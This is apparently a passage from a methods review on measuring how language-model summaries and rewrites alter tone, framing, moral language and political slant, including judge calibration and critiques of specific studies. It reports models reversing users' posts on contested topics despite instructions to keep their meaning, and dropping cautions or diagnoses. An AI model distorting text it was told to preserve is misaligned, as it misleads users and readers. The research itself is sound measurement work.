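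A judge biased toward yes will exaggerate the harshness of rewrites if it is asked only "Is the rewrite harsher than the source?" Researchers can ask about each text separately, so that a constant bias cancels when the answers are compared, or ask both whether the rewrite is harsher and whether it is kinder. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) recommends the second approach for moral dilemmas and explains it with a simple model. The probability that a model endorses an option is σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's underlying leaning, m is the effect of the question's form, and s sets how decisive the answers are. Because the sign of m flips with the form of the question, averaging the log-odds of the two answers removes m and leaves θ/s.

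The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, using identical prompts. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was highest for sentiment, at 0.85, and only 0.32 for the integrity of a company's culture. Differences between calls that were consistent across models accounted for 34% of the variation in scores. Another 33% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and the remaining 32% from models differing in how they scored particular calls. Scoring a source and its rewrite with the same judge removes the overall differences between models but not their differences over particular texts.

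More explicit instructions didn't help. When Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count specific items, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text, the correlation fell to 0.23, partly because the models badly miscounted the words, which a program should count instead. Pairs of highly confident models agreed no better. In a smaller test with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, agreement on the ratio of specific items to text length rose from 0.37 to 0.61, while agreement on sentiment barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92.

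High agreement between judges doesn't show what they measure. The seven models' average sentiment score correlated only 0.29 with the standard word list for financial texts. The two instruments therefore share less than a tenth of their variation and could easily disagree about whether a set of rewrites is harsher. A large sample can make even a weak correlation statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that two instruments measure the same thing. Ao and colleagues nevertheless take a significant correlation between model-based and word-list features as confirmation that they do.

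Agreement with human coders has a similar limit. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, points out that a model may reach the right code through something that only accompanies the quality being measured. For example, a judge might mark texts as loaded because they discuss politics. It would agree well with human coders on a mixture of editorials and recipes, but it would give a political article and its neutralized version the same rating.

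These errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 37 annotation tasks, including labelling frames, stance and tone, and estimated this risk at 31 to 50%, depending on the model. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that researchers can't assess such errors without a validation sample of texts that people have also labelled.

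### Paired differences

Whatever the instrument, the basic quantity is the paired difference d = score(output) − score(source). If higher scores are more positive, a negative d means that the model made the text more negative. Researchers can summarize d over many texts in several ways:

- the mean of d gives the direction of change;
- the mean of its absolute value, |d|, gives the typical size of a change, whichever way it goes;
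- the share of texts whose label changes gives how often a text crosses from one category to another.

If four rewrites differ in score from their sources by −0.3, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, the mean difference is 0 and the mean absolute difference is 0.2. The share of changed labels depends on the sources' original scores. With the boundary at zero, a change from +0.05 to −0.05 gives a text a new label, but a larger change from −0.2 to −0.9 doesn't.

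Random error has little effect on the mean of d in a large sample, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it inflates the standard deviation of d and the mean of |d|. Suppose each score carries a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the model changes nothing, d then has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the mean of |d| is about 0.11.

Labeling errors can also make word choice appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a two-way label, loaded or not loaded, is wrong 10% of the time, independently for source and output. An unchanged pair appears to change when exactly one of its labels is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. Because the error rate is the same for source and output, half of these pairs appear to become loaded and half appear to become not loaded, so the errors produce no net shift.

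This calls for caution about the broadcast interviews that Alessa and colleagues studied, where 21.9% of Llama-3-8B's summaries received a different label from their source. With three labels, a judge that mislabeled 12% of texts, and chose evenly between the two wrong labels, would produce about that figure even if every summary kept its source's true label. The true share of false changes is probably lower, since the judge may well make the same mistake on an interview and its summary. The net drift of 1.3 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points over 1,000 pairs, so it is compatible with no drift.

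*Framing the Narrative* (2026) offers some direct evidence that averages are more stable than counts of changed labels. It tested whether ten models took on the political slant of the terms and premises in a prompt, with three model judges scoring the stance of the replies. Using each judge alone gave 60 separate estimates of the effect, all positive and significant. The count of stance reversals, which relies on a cut-off, depended much more on how the judge used the scale.

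### Omission and injection

A paired difference also mixes changes of wording with changes of content. In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (July 2026 revision), the finance researchers William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal call the two ways of changing content omission and injection. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they examine how each affects summaries of S&P 500 companies' risk disclosures and earnings calls from 2005 to 2024, using GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Boustanifar and Mansouri contrast this work with their own. A model can preserve everything in a text and still score it differently from another model, so good summaries don't guarantee good measurement.

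In the first rewrite of the shelter sentence, the missing complaints are an omission and "embattled" is an injection. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives a more consequential case from a Lockheed Martin earnings call. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence project "the main new upside". It left out that nobody could yet put a figure on Golden Dome, and that management couldn't rule out further problems with older helicopter and missile programs. Another model made investment decisions from the full call, this summary, and a summary that kept both cautions. Its decision was positive for this summary and neutral for the other two texts.

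The summary contains hardly any loaded wording, so most of the change comes from what it omits. If an instrument adds up scores for separate statements, researchers can divide the total change exactly:

change in total = change in wording of kept statements + score of added statements − score of dropped statements

Matching the statements takes work, and a model judge that does the matching will make its own errors. But only the first term measures the model's changes in wording, which are usually what researchers studying paraphrase want to measure. For the Lockheed summary, the last term would probably be the largest, because dropping a negative statement raises the total.

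### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers can correct a rate of loaded texts if they know how often the instrument errs. Sensitivity is the share of truly loaded texts that it marks as loaded, and specificity is the share of truly neutral texts that it marks as neutral. The observed rate adds the loaded texts it catches to the neutral texts it marks by mistake:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

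Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating the two error rates from a human-labelled calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study of peer review, where a judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968). The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, with the stated assumption that both rates were constant across them.

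That assumption is the weak point for comparisons of human and model prose. Suppose 30% of sources and 30% of rewrites are truly loaded, and sensitivity is 0.8 for both. If specificity is 0.9 on human prose and 0.8 on model prose, the observed rates are

- for human prose, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%;
- for model prose, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

The measured shift is 7 points, although the true shift is zero. Correcting each rate with its own specificity gives 30% for both. But if the researcher calibrates only on human prose and applies those error rates to everything, the model's rate becomes (0.38 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7 = 40%, which increases the false shift from 7 points to 10.

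*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and any mismatch in calibration grows in proportion to 1/J. Fiedler had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, mark answers to exam questions by Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each judge's J was fairly similar for the two models in mathematics but not in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's, and Gemma 4 had 0.18 and 0.53. In one case, using the same calibration for both models made the better model come out as clearly worse.

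These judges marked answers as right or wrong, which is a different task from finding loaded words. But if error rates can differ this much between two language models, they can presumably also differ between a model and a journalist. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists poorer performance on particular linguistic styles among the causes of systematic error. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes another possible cause, which is that some judges tend to favour their own output, so it is unwise to let the same model write and judge.

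Researchers therefore need to check an instrument on both human and model prose, but Pastorino and Moosavi, for instance, calibrated their judges only on summaries written by models. The check requires only about 200 truly neutral texts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.9 and 0.8. If 30% of texts are truly value-laden, researchers would have to label about 280 of each kind to get that many neutral ones. But the labels also contain errors, and *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* warns that unreliable human labels can misdirect the correction. When annotators agree as little as the linguistics students in the previous section did, researchers would do better to improve the labels first.

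### Controls

Human paraphrases written under the same instructions provide a comparison group. If they shift the score by −0.05 on average and the model's paraphrases shift it by −0.08, only the remaining −0.03 needs an explanation specific to the model. The comparison would still be distorted if the instrument's errors differ between human and model prose, so the instrument still needs to be calibrated on both.

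Blind coding is as useful for model judges as for people. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, found that telling a model what its scores were for, such as predicting stock returns, biased the scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares judges that see only a text with judges that also learn it is a revision, or see an earlier score. It concludes that seeing earlier scores makes the evaluation less independent. A judge should therefore see each text alone. Blinding is never complete, because a text's style may still reveal that a model wrote it.

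Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to measure in several ways and report all the results. This helps most when the methods have different errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that repeated samples from judges add little when errors are correlated. If the errors of three equally good judges correlate at 0.5, averaging them cuts the error variance by only a third, and adding more such judges could never cut it by more than half. A shift found with both a word list and a model judge is therefore more convincing than one found with two model judges, because the errors of a word list and a model judge are probably less correlated.

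Researchers can also test a measure with prompts that should affect the score in a known way. They ask the model for a harsher version of each source, which should lower the score, a kinder one, which should raise it, and one that only reorders clauses or swaps neutral synonyms, which should leave it unchanged. The neutral version is the most informative. If human readers confirm that its edits are neutral, an average shift in the score estimates how much the measure reacts to model prose itself. The harsher and kinder versions are an easier test than planted single-word changes, like those used to check human annotators, because a model told to be harsh will probably exaggerate.

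## Summaries compared with their sources and with human summaries

News archives and shopping sites supply thousands of texts for models to summarize, and some news articles already come with a human summary. Studies of how models change the wording of these texts seem to conflict. Models framed BBC stories more often than people did, but they also dropped much of the moral language in news articles and toned down product reviews. Much of this conflict comes from the studies' use of different baselines.

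### Framing in summaries of BBC articles

The benchmark by Pastorino and Moosavi covers 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. The source articles come from XSum, a widely used collection of BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence human summary. The systems date from 2024 or earlier and range from small models such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

Pastorino and Moosavi count a summary as framed if it presents the article through a recognizable interpretation, for example by selective emphasis, evaluative wording or blame, and as not framed if it only reports the main event. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) label each summary by majority vote. To check these labels, an expert in linguistics and framing analysis labelled 320 randomly chosen model summaries and consulted a second expert about doubtful ones. Kappa between the majority-vote labels and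 the expert labels was 0.616, which counts as substantial agreement on a widely used scale.

The expert agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels. The expert also judged 16.3% of the summaries the jury had labelled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each "framed" label as 0.778 and each "not framed" label as 0.163, and average these values over a system's summaries. If the jury marks half of a system's summaries as framed, its calibrated rate is 0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5 × 0.163, or about 47%.

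On this measure, people framed about 53% of political stories, the highest human rate among six topics, and about 31% of health and science stories, the lowest. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many exceeded it for health and science. Small models often fell below the human rates, possibly because their summaries were too poor to convey a frame.

Large models as a group framed more than small ones, but within a family such as T5 or GPT, the larger versions tended to frame slightly less, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Further training on XSum seems to matter more. Models with this training had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions (95% confidence interval). One-sentence summaries therefore don't have to have a high framing rate. The further-trained models probably pick up the plainer style of the BBC summaries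 in XSum.

### Problems with the human baseline

The expert labelled only summaries by models, so nobody knows whether the jury makes the same mistakes on human ones. The published figures imply that the jury recognizes about 80% of framed model summaries and wrongly marks about 18% of unframed ones. If it wrongly marked only 10% of unframed human summaries, the human rate could come out about 3 points too low, and models would seem to frame more than people even if they didn't. A human rate that came out too high would hide part of a real difference. A few hundred expert labels for human summaries would largely settle this.

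The weights would distort the rates even if the jury were equally accurate on both kinds of prose. Each weight is the chance that a summary with a given jury label is framed, estimated from a sample where roughly 45% of summaries were framed. Where framing is rarer, a larger share of the jury's "framed" labels are wrong, so 0.778 is too high. Where framing is more common, a larger share of its "not framed" labels are wrong, so 0.163 is too low. The weighting therefore pulls rates toward 45%, and no system could score below 16.3% or above 77.8%.

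Correcting for sensitivity and specificity instead would put the human rates at roughly 10% for health and science and two-thirds for politics, if the jury is equally accurate on all topics and on human prose. It would also widen the gaps between models and people, so this flaw doesn't weaken the finding that capable models frame more. But 31% and 53% are poor estimates of how often people frame these stories.

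Length may explain part of the gap, since a longer text has more room for a loaded phrase. Framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, so some systems evidently wrote far more than one sentence. Pastorino and Moosavi treat length as a minor factor because its correlation with framing across all the summaries is only 0.19. But length could still have a large effect on the comparison with people, especially if the models that exceeded the human rate also wrote the most. Comparing only summaries of similar length would be a fairer test.

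The benchmark also doesn't show whether a frame came from the model or the article. Suppose a BBC article about a flood is mostly about ministers who ignored warnings. A person summarizes it as "Floods have killed four people in the north", and a model as "Ministers ignored warnings before floods that killed four". The jury would probably mark only the model's version as framed, although it is arguably more faithful to the article. To find frames that a model has added, researchers would need to label the articles too and record which frame each text uses. Recording the frame would also help in comparing systems, because two with the same framing rate could favour opposite sides.

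### Changes of tone in interviews and reviews

Alessa and colleagues compared summaries directly with their sources, using the broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labeled the sentiment in both datasets. The researchers call it a framing change when a summary's label differs from its source's, though it is a change of sentiment.

In the first version of the study, from July 2025, four models changed the label in 21.86% of summaries on average. The average rose to 26.42% in the December version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). The increase comes from two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3 changed the label of 46% of interviews and 28% of reviews, and Gemma 3 changed the label of 42% and 27%. The average is a poor guide to any particular model, since the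 lowest rate was 14.5%, for Llama 3 8B on reviews.

The first version also reports which labels changed into which. The table gives each change as a percentage of all summaries. The last column shows the changes toward positive minus the changes toward negative.

| Source and model | Neutral to positive | Negative to positive | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative | Positive to negative | Positive to neutral | Net |
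|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.9 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 | +3.6 |
| Interviews, Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | +1.3 |
| Interviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 | +1.9 |
| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 2.6 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | +6.6 |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.4 | −0.2 |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
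| Reviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.2 | +0.3 |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 21.2 | −13.1 |

The net drift is mostly small. With 1,000 texts of each kind, its standard error is between 1 and 2 points. Only Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, clearly drifted further than chance would explain on both kinds of text, in opposite directions on the two. GPT-3.5-turbo's drift on interviews is borderline.

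Labels shifted toward neutral more consistently in reviews than in interviews. For every model, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the label changes in reviews ended at neutral. In interviews, the changes to and from neutral were closer to balanced.

Alessa and colleagues infer from this that models tend to play down positive sentiment in reviews. But the percentages depend on how many reviews were positive to begin with. If 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 were negative, GPT-3.5-turbo would have moved 11% of the positive ones and 26% of the negative ones to neutral, toning down criticism more than praise. It is safer to conclude that the models toned down both.

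UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says that models introduce a positive framing, which makes customers more likely to buy. This seems to contradict the finding above, but it describes the purchasing experiment, not the summaries in general. In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that the experiment used summaries that had turned neutral or negative reviews positive. In the first version, only about 4% of each model's review summaries did this. The press release also gives 26.5% as the rate of changed sentiment in reviews, but the published average of 26.42% includes the interviews. For reviews alone, the six models average 22.4%.

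Some of the label changes are probably errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. When asked to rate the product from 1 to 5, it matched the customer's star rating on 92% of 500 reviews, but this test didn't include interviews or summaries. If the judge mislabeled 8% of texts, with independent errors, about 15% of the summaries that kept their source's label would appear to change it. That is roughly the rate measured for GPT-3.5-turbo and both Llama models on reviews. As with the interviews, the figure would be lower if the judge made the same mistakes on a source and its summary.

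One of the study's examples of changed sentiment is doubtful. A customer calls a Samsung tablet "fun" and "useful" and enjoys it most of the time, but complains about its storage, speakers and battery and is returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary keeps several complaints and the return but only a little of the praise, leaving out that the customer mostly enjoyed the tablet. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But a review from a customer who is returning the tablet is arguably already negative, in which case the sentiment didn't change.

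The reviews weren't typical either. The team told peer reviewers that it chose the 1,000 longest that would fit the models' limits, although the first version of the study describes them as a random sample. Long reviews are more likely to mix praise and complaints, and a small change in emphasis can change a mixed review's label. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary two-line reviews.

Summaries resembled the first third of a text more than its middle, as measured by embedding similarity. In the published version, this difference exceeded a threshold of 0.05 in 10.12% of summaries. The opening of an interview often introduces the subject, so a good human summary might show the same tendency.

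One peer reviewer objected that the study by Alessa and colleagues had no human summaries for comparison, and that some changes of tone might be reasonable editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarizers aren't feasible, so the practical question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That answer is fair for a shopping site deciding whether to publish automatic summaries, but it doesn't show how much of the change a human summarizer would also have made.

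Asking for an unbiased summary didn't reliably reduce label changes. Alessa and colleagues told the models to avoid framing bias and preserve the original sentiment. With Llama 3 8B, the rate of changed labels barely moved, from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. On reviews, the rate fell from 34.5% to 25.5% with Phi-3-mini but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% with Llama 3.2 3B. Making negative words less likely during generation also had mixed results. With Llama 3 8B, the rate fell slightly on reviews, to 13.6%, but rose to 24.9% on interviews.

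### Swapping gender in care records

A summary's tone can differ from its source's for many reasons. Rickman isolated one of them, the person's gender, by giving models two versions of the same care record that differed only in their gendered words. Any consistent difference between the summaries must therefore come from how the model responds to those words. Comparing summaries of different men's and women's records would not have isolated gender, since the men and women might have had different illnesses or living arrangements.

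Rickman had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation in each record and then write a version with the gender changed. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each. Of the 617 records that passed, 361 were originally about women and 256 about men.

Four models (Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 7B, and two models from 2019, BART and T5) then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs whose inputs differed only in gender.

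Gemma's summaries scored as more negative for men on both of the sentiment tools that Rickman kept. The gaps were small, at 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. The two tools' scores were barely correlated (0.09), and their results were opposite on whether longer summaries were more positive. The matching results for Gemma are therefore some evidence of a real difference, but neither score shows what Gemma did differently.

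The word counts are more informative. Rickman compared how often each word appeared in the summaries for men and for women, leaving out very common words and any that weren't in an English dictionary. With so many words, some would differ by chance, so he adjusted for the number of tests and required a significant result in a separate regression. Gemma had 34 words that passed both tests, BART had 21, T5 had two and Llama 3 had none. The table gives some of Gemma's counts.

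| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| needs | 3,656 | 3,209 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

Gemma tended to begin summaries about women by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and summaries about men by describing the person. It described men more often than women as having a "complex medical history", and women more often than men as managing "despite" their difficulties. In one pair of summaries, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the woman's "health complications".

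The 18 uses of "disabled" for men could come from only a few records, because the same model wrote six summaries per gender for each record, and these probably shared many phrases. The counts for "text" and "describe" are much too large for this to matter.

Gemma was more explicit about men's problems but not otherwise harsher about men. It used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. But it used subjective words, such as "dirty" and "rude", almost equally often for both sexes. Rickman counted 22,143 for women and 22,153 for men. A coder who marked only loaded adjectives would probably have missed most of Gemma's bias, because it consisted of vague wording and omitted diagnoses.

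A search for 54 medical terms supports this. Across all four models' summaries, Rickman found only 18 cases in which a model added a diagnosis that wasn't in the record. So when a diagnosis appeared only in the man's summary, Gemma had almost always left it out of the woman's.

Swapping measures only the difference between the two versions. Suppose a model lowers the sentiment of men's records by 0.10 and of women's by 0.06, a gap of 0.04. A model that raises men's records by 0.06 and women's by 0.10 has the same gap, though it makes everyone sound better off. To tell these models apart, researchers would also have to score each summary against its record, and they would again have to decide how much tone should change when a text gets shorter.

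The finding of no gender bias in Llama 3's summaries may not hold in other settings. Llama 3 had prepared the records it later summarized, so they were already in its own style. The records were also short, at 200 to 500 words. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarized Wikipedia content.

### Moral language in news articles

A summary can report an article's facts correctly but lose its moral judgments. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) give the example of an article that quotes campaign groups harshly condemning an American climate plan. A summary that said "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate but much milder.

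Liscio and colleagues used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the words for morally charged events, about 24 per article. They held back 60 articles for testing and had three open models summarize them in up to 200 words, using five kinds of prompt. The plain prompt asked only for a summary. Another asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three also told it to keep particular words, chosen by the model itself, by the annotators, or by a smaller model trained on the annotators' labels.

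People then rated the summaries by Llama 3 70B, the model with the best automatic scores. Two crowd workers per article highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them, from 1 to 5. Eight media and communication experts rated the summaries of 24 articles, also from 1 to 5, and explained their preferences. The last two columns of the table show what share of the experts' comments on each kind of summary mentioned lost or added moral framing.

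| Prompt | Marked words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Framing lost | Framing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 57.9% | 2.6% |
| Preserve moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 34.7% | 14.3% |
| Keep words the model lists | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 21.3% | 23.4% |
| Keep words annotators marked | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| Keep words a trained model finds | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

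A 200-word summary must omit some moral language, but the plain summaries omitted more than the length limit required. Other prompts kept more of it within the same limit, with little change in automatic measures of quality. The experts rated the plain summaries significantly lower than all the others. The crowd workers saw smaller differences and significantly preferred only the two kinds of summary that used words from annotators or the trained model.

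A model asked to preserve moral framing sometimes added moral judgments to passages that were neutral in the article. This was most common when the model itself chose which words to preserve. Its list matched the annotators' choices poorly, with an F-score of 0.22, compared with 0.47 for the trained model. The expert results come from only 24 articles, though, and the percentages count comments, not summaries.

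The number of moral words kept in a summary did not correlate significantly with its crowd rating for any of the five prompts, so counting them is a poor substitute for asking readers. Keeping the words does seem to help, though, because passages in which a marked word was kept got higher ratings than average. One likely reason for the mismatch is that articles with more moral language give a summary both more words to keep and more to lose. Consistent with this, workers who highlighted more passages tended to give lower ratings.

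Part of the loss occurs because summaries drop quotations, which made up 9% of the text of the test articles but contained 16% of the marked words. The articles had 4.3 quotations on average and the plain summaries had 1.2. Prompts that listed words to keep raised the summaries' average to between 3.3 and 4.0. Quoting also shows whose judgment a word expresses. A summary that calls the plan shameful without attributing the word to the campaigners keeps the moral word but presents their opinion as the reporter's, and a word count would not distinguish this from a quotation.

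These losses are compatible with the high framing rates in the BBC summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi checked whether a model's summary had any frame and compared it with a short human summary, while Liscio and colleagues measured how much of the article's moral framing survived. A summary can lose three-quarters of an article's moral words and still present a clear interpretation of the story. It might even add an interpretation, since a phrase such as "a growing scandal" takes little space.

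### Political slant

In 2024, before the current chatbots had their role in news, Yuhan Liu and colleagues introduced P3Sum, a summarization system designed to preserve the author's political perspective. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that political stance can drift when developers optimize a summarizer in the standard way.

Kennedy and colleagues tested whether the way a model labels political slant matches the way it writes. They used nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The models first labelled 12,000 news articles as left, center or right, and the researchers compared these labels with ones from AllSides, an American organization that rates media bias. Each model then summarized another 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), once faithfully and once each from a centrist,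 left-wing and right-wing perspective. Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the summaries.

The models were poor at labelling the articles' political leaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 48.0% correct, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%, where guessing would give 33%. The commercial models labelled too many articles centrist. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge for the second stage, was also unreliable on ordinary news, with a kappa of 0.205, which implies about 47% correct.

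Gemini did recognize open slant. It labelled 95% of Grok 4's summaries left when Grok wrote from the left, and 83% right when it wrote from the right. The figures were 89% and 61% for GPT-5, and 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini labelled most of the remaining summaries center. For all the commercial models, its labels matched the intended slant less often on the right than on the left. With only one judge, it is unclear whether the models wrote weaker right-wing summaries or Gemini was less likely to label a text right-wing.

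A model's accuracy in labelling articles was a poor predictor of how it wrote. Grok 4 labelled 42.9% of articles correctly, a lower share than Claude or GPT-5, but produced the most recognizable slant when asked to. Testing whether a model can spot bias therefore cannot replace examining the text it writes.

The faithful summaries matter most for detecting unrequested changes, but they provide only weak evidence of such changes. For the five commercial models, Gemini's label matched the AllSides label of the original article for 41 to 44% of summaries. Kennedy and colleagues see a general pull toward the center in both labelling and writing. But Gemini's label matched for only about 47% of full articles, so summarizing seems to have lowered the match rate by a few points at most, and the two figures come from different articles.

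They suggest that cautious safety training causes the pull toward the center and that Grok 4 has had less of that training. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without it. Gemini's tendency to choose the label "center" could produce much of the same pattern. They could test for a real shift by having Gemini label the 1,000 original articles too, then counting how many faithful summaries moved left, right or to the center from their source's label.

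## Rewrites that are told to keep the meaning

A summary has to leave things out, so some change of tone or emphasis is unavoidable. A rewrite of about the same length can keep everything, so if a model is told to preserve the meaning of short posts and still moves them toward one side of an argument, lack of space can't be the reason. Researchers have looked for such shifts in social media posts, student essays and debate arguments. Their results seem to conflict, because some show a move toward neutrality, some toward one side, and some toward the extremes.

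### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues ran the most direct test in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (May 2026, later revised). They used Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and single-sentence arguments from the web on eight topics such as gun control, the death penalty and school uniforms. Abortion is in both sets, so there are 13 topics in total. Each text came with a label for or against its topic.

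Nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families rewrote the posts and turned the arguments into posts. Each model had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For the Twitter posts, the three requests were to improve the post, polish it, and make it more engaging. The last request works against the standing instruction, since a strong opinion is often more engaging than a hedged one. Each model wrote five versions of each text for each request, or 15 rewrites per text.

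Much as in the stance scores described earlier, the researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour of the topic and the average of those against it. They did this with five embedding models and averaged the scores, giving more weight to models that had classified a held-out set of human texts more accurately.

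If the original scores x and the rewrite scores y, the bias is y − x. The researchers estimated its average for each model and topic with a mixed-effects model:

bias = overall average + effect of the original stance + effect of the particular text + effect of the particular request

The text and request effects account for the similarity between rewrites that share a post or a request. Without them, 15 rewrites of one odd post would count as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

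Google's Gemma 3 12B moved the Twitter posts in favour of every topic except atheism, and all six shifts were statistically significant. The other models did much the same, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a press release about the study, lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions that models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

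Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude from these estimates any rewrite that crossed to the other side of 0.5, reasoning that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their views. They report the crossings separately. The table gives the percentage of texts on each side that crossed, for Gemma 3 12B and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine. The figures for gun control, marijuana and the death penalty come from the arguments, and the rest come from the Twitter posts.

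| Topic | Gemma, against to for | Gemma, for to against | GPT, against to for | GPT, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Marijuana legalization | 26.0 | 1.3 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
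| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

On most topics, nearly all the crossings go in one direction. GPT-5.6-luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, and its few reversals on atheism lean slightly the other way. Crossings are the largest changes and mostly go in the direction of the bias, so leaving them out understates the average bias.

Some of these reversals are obvious. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post calling abortion murder into a tribute to a strong woman, with a pro-choice hashtag. Ministral turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, which carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into a sincere call for climate action. The second reversal seems to come from misreading sarcasm rather than from a political preference, but the post's position is reversed either way.

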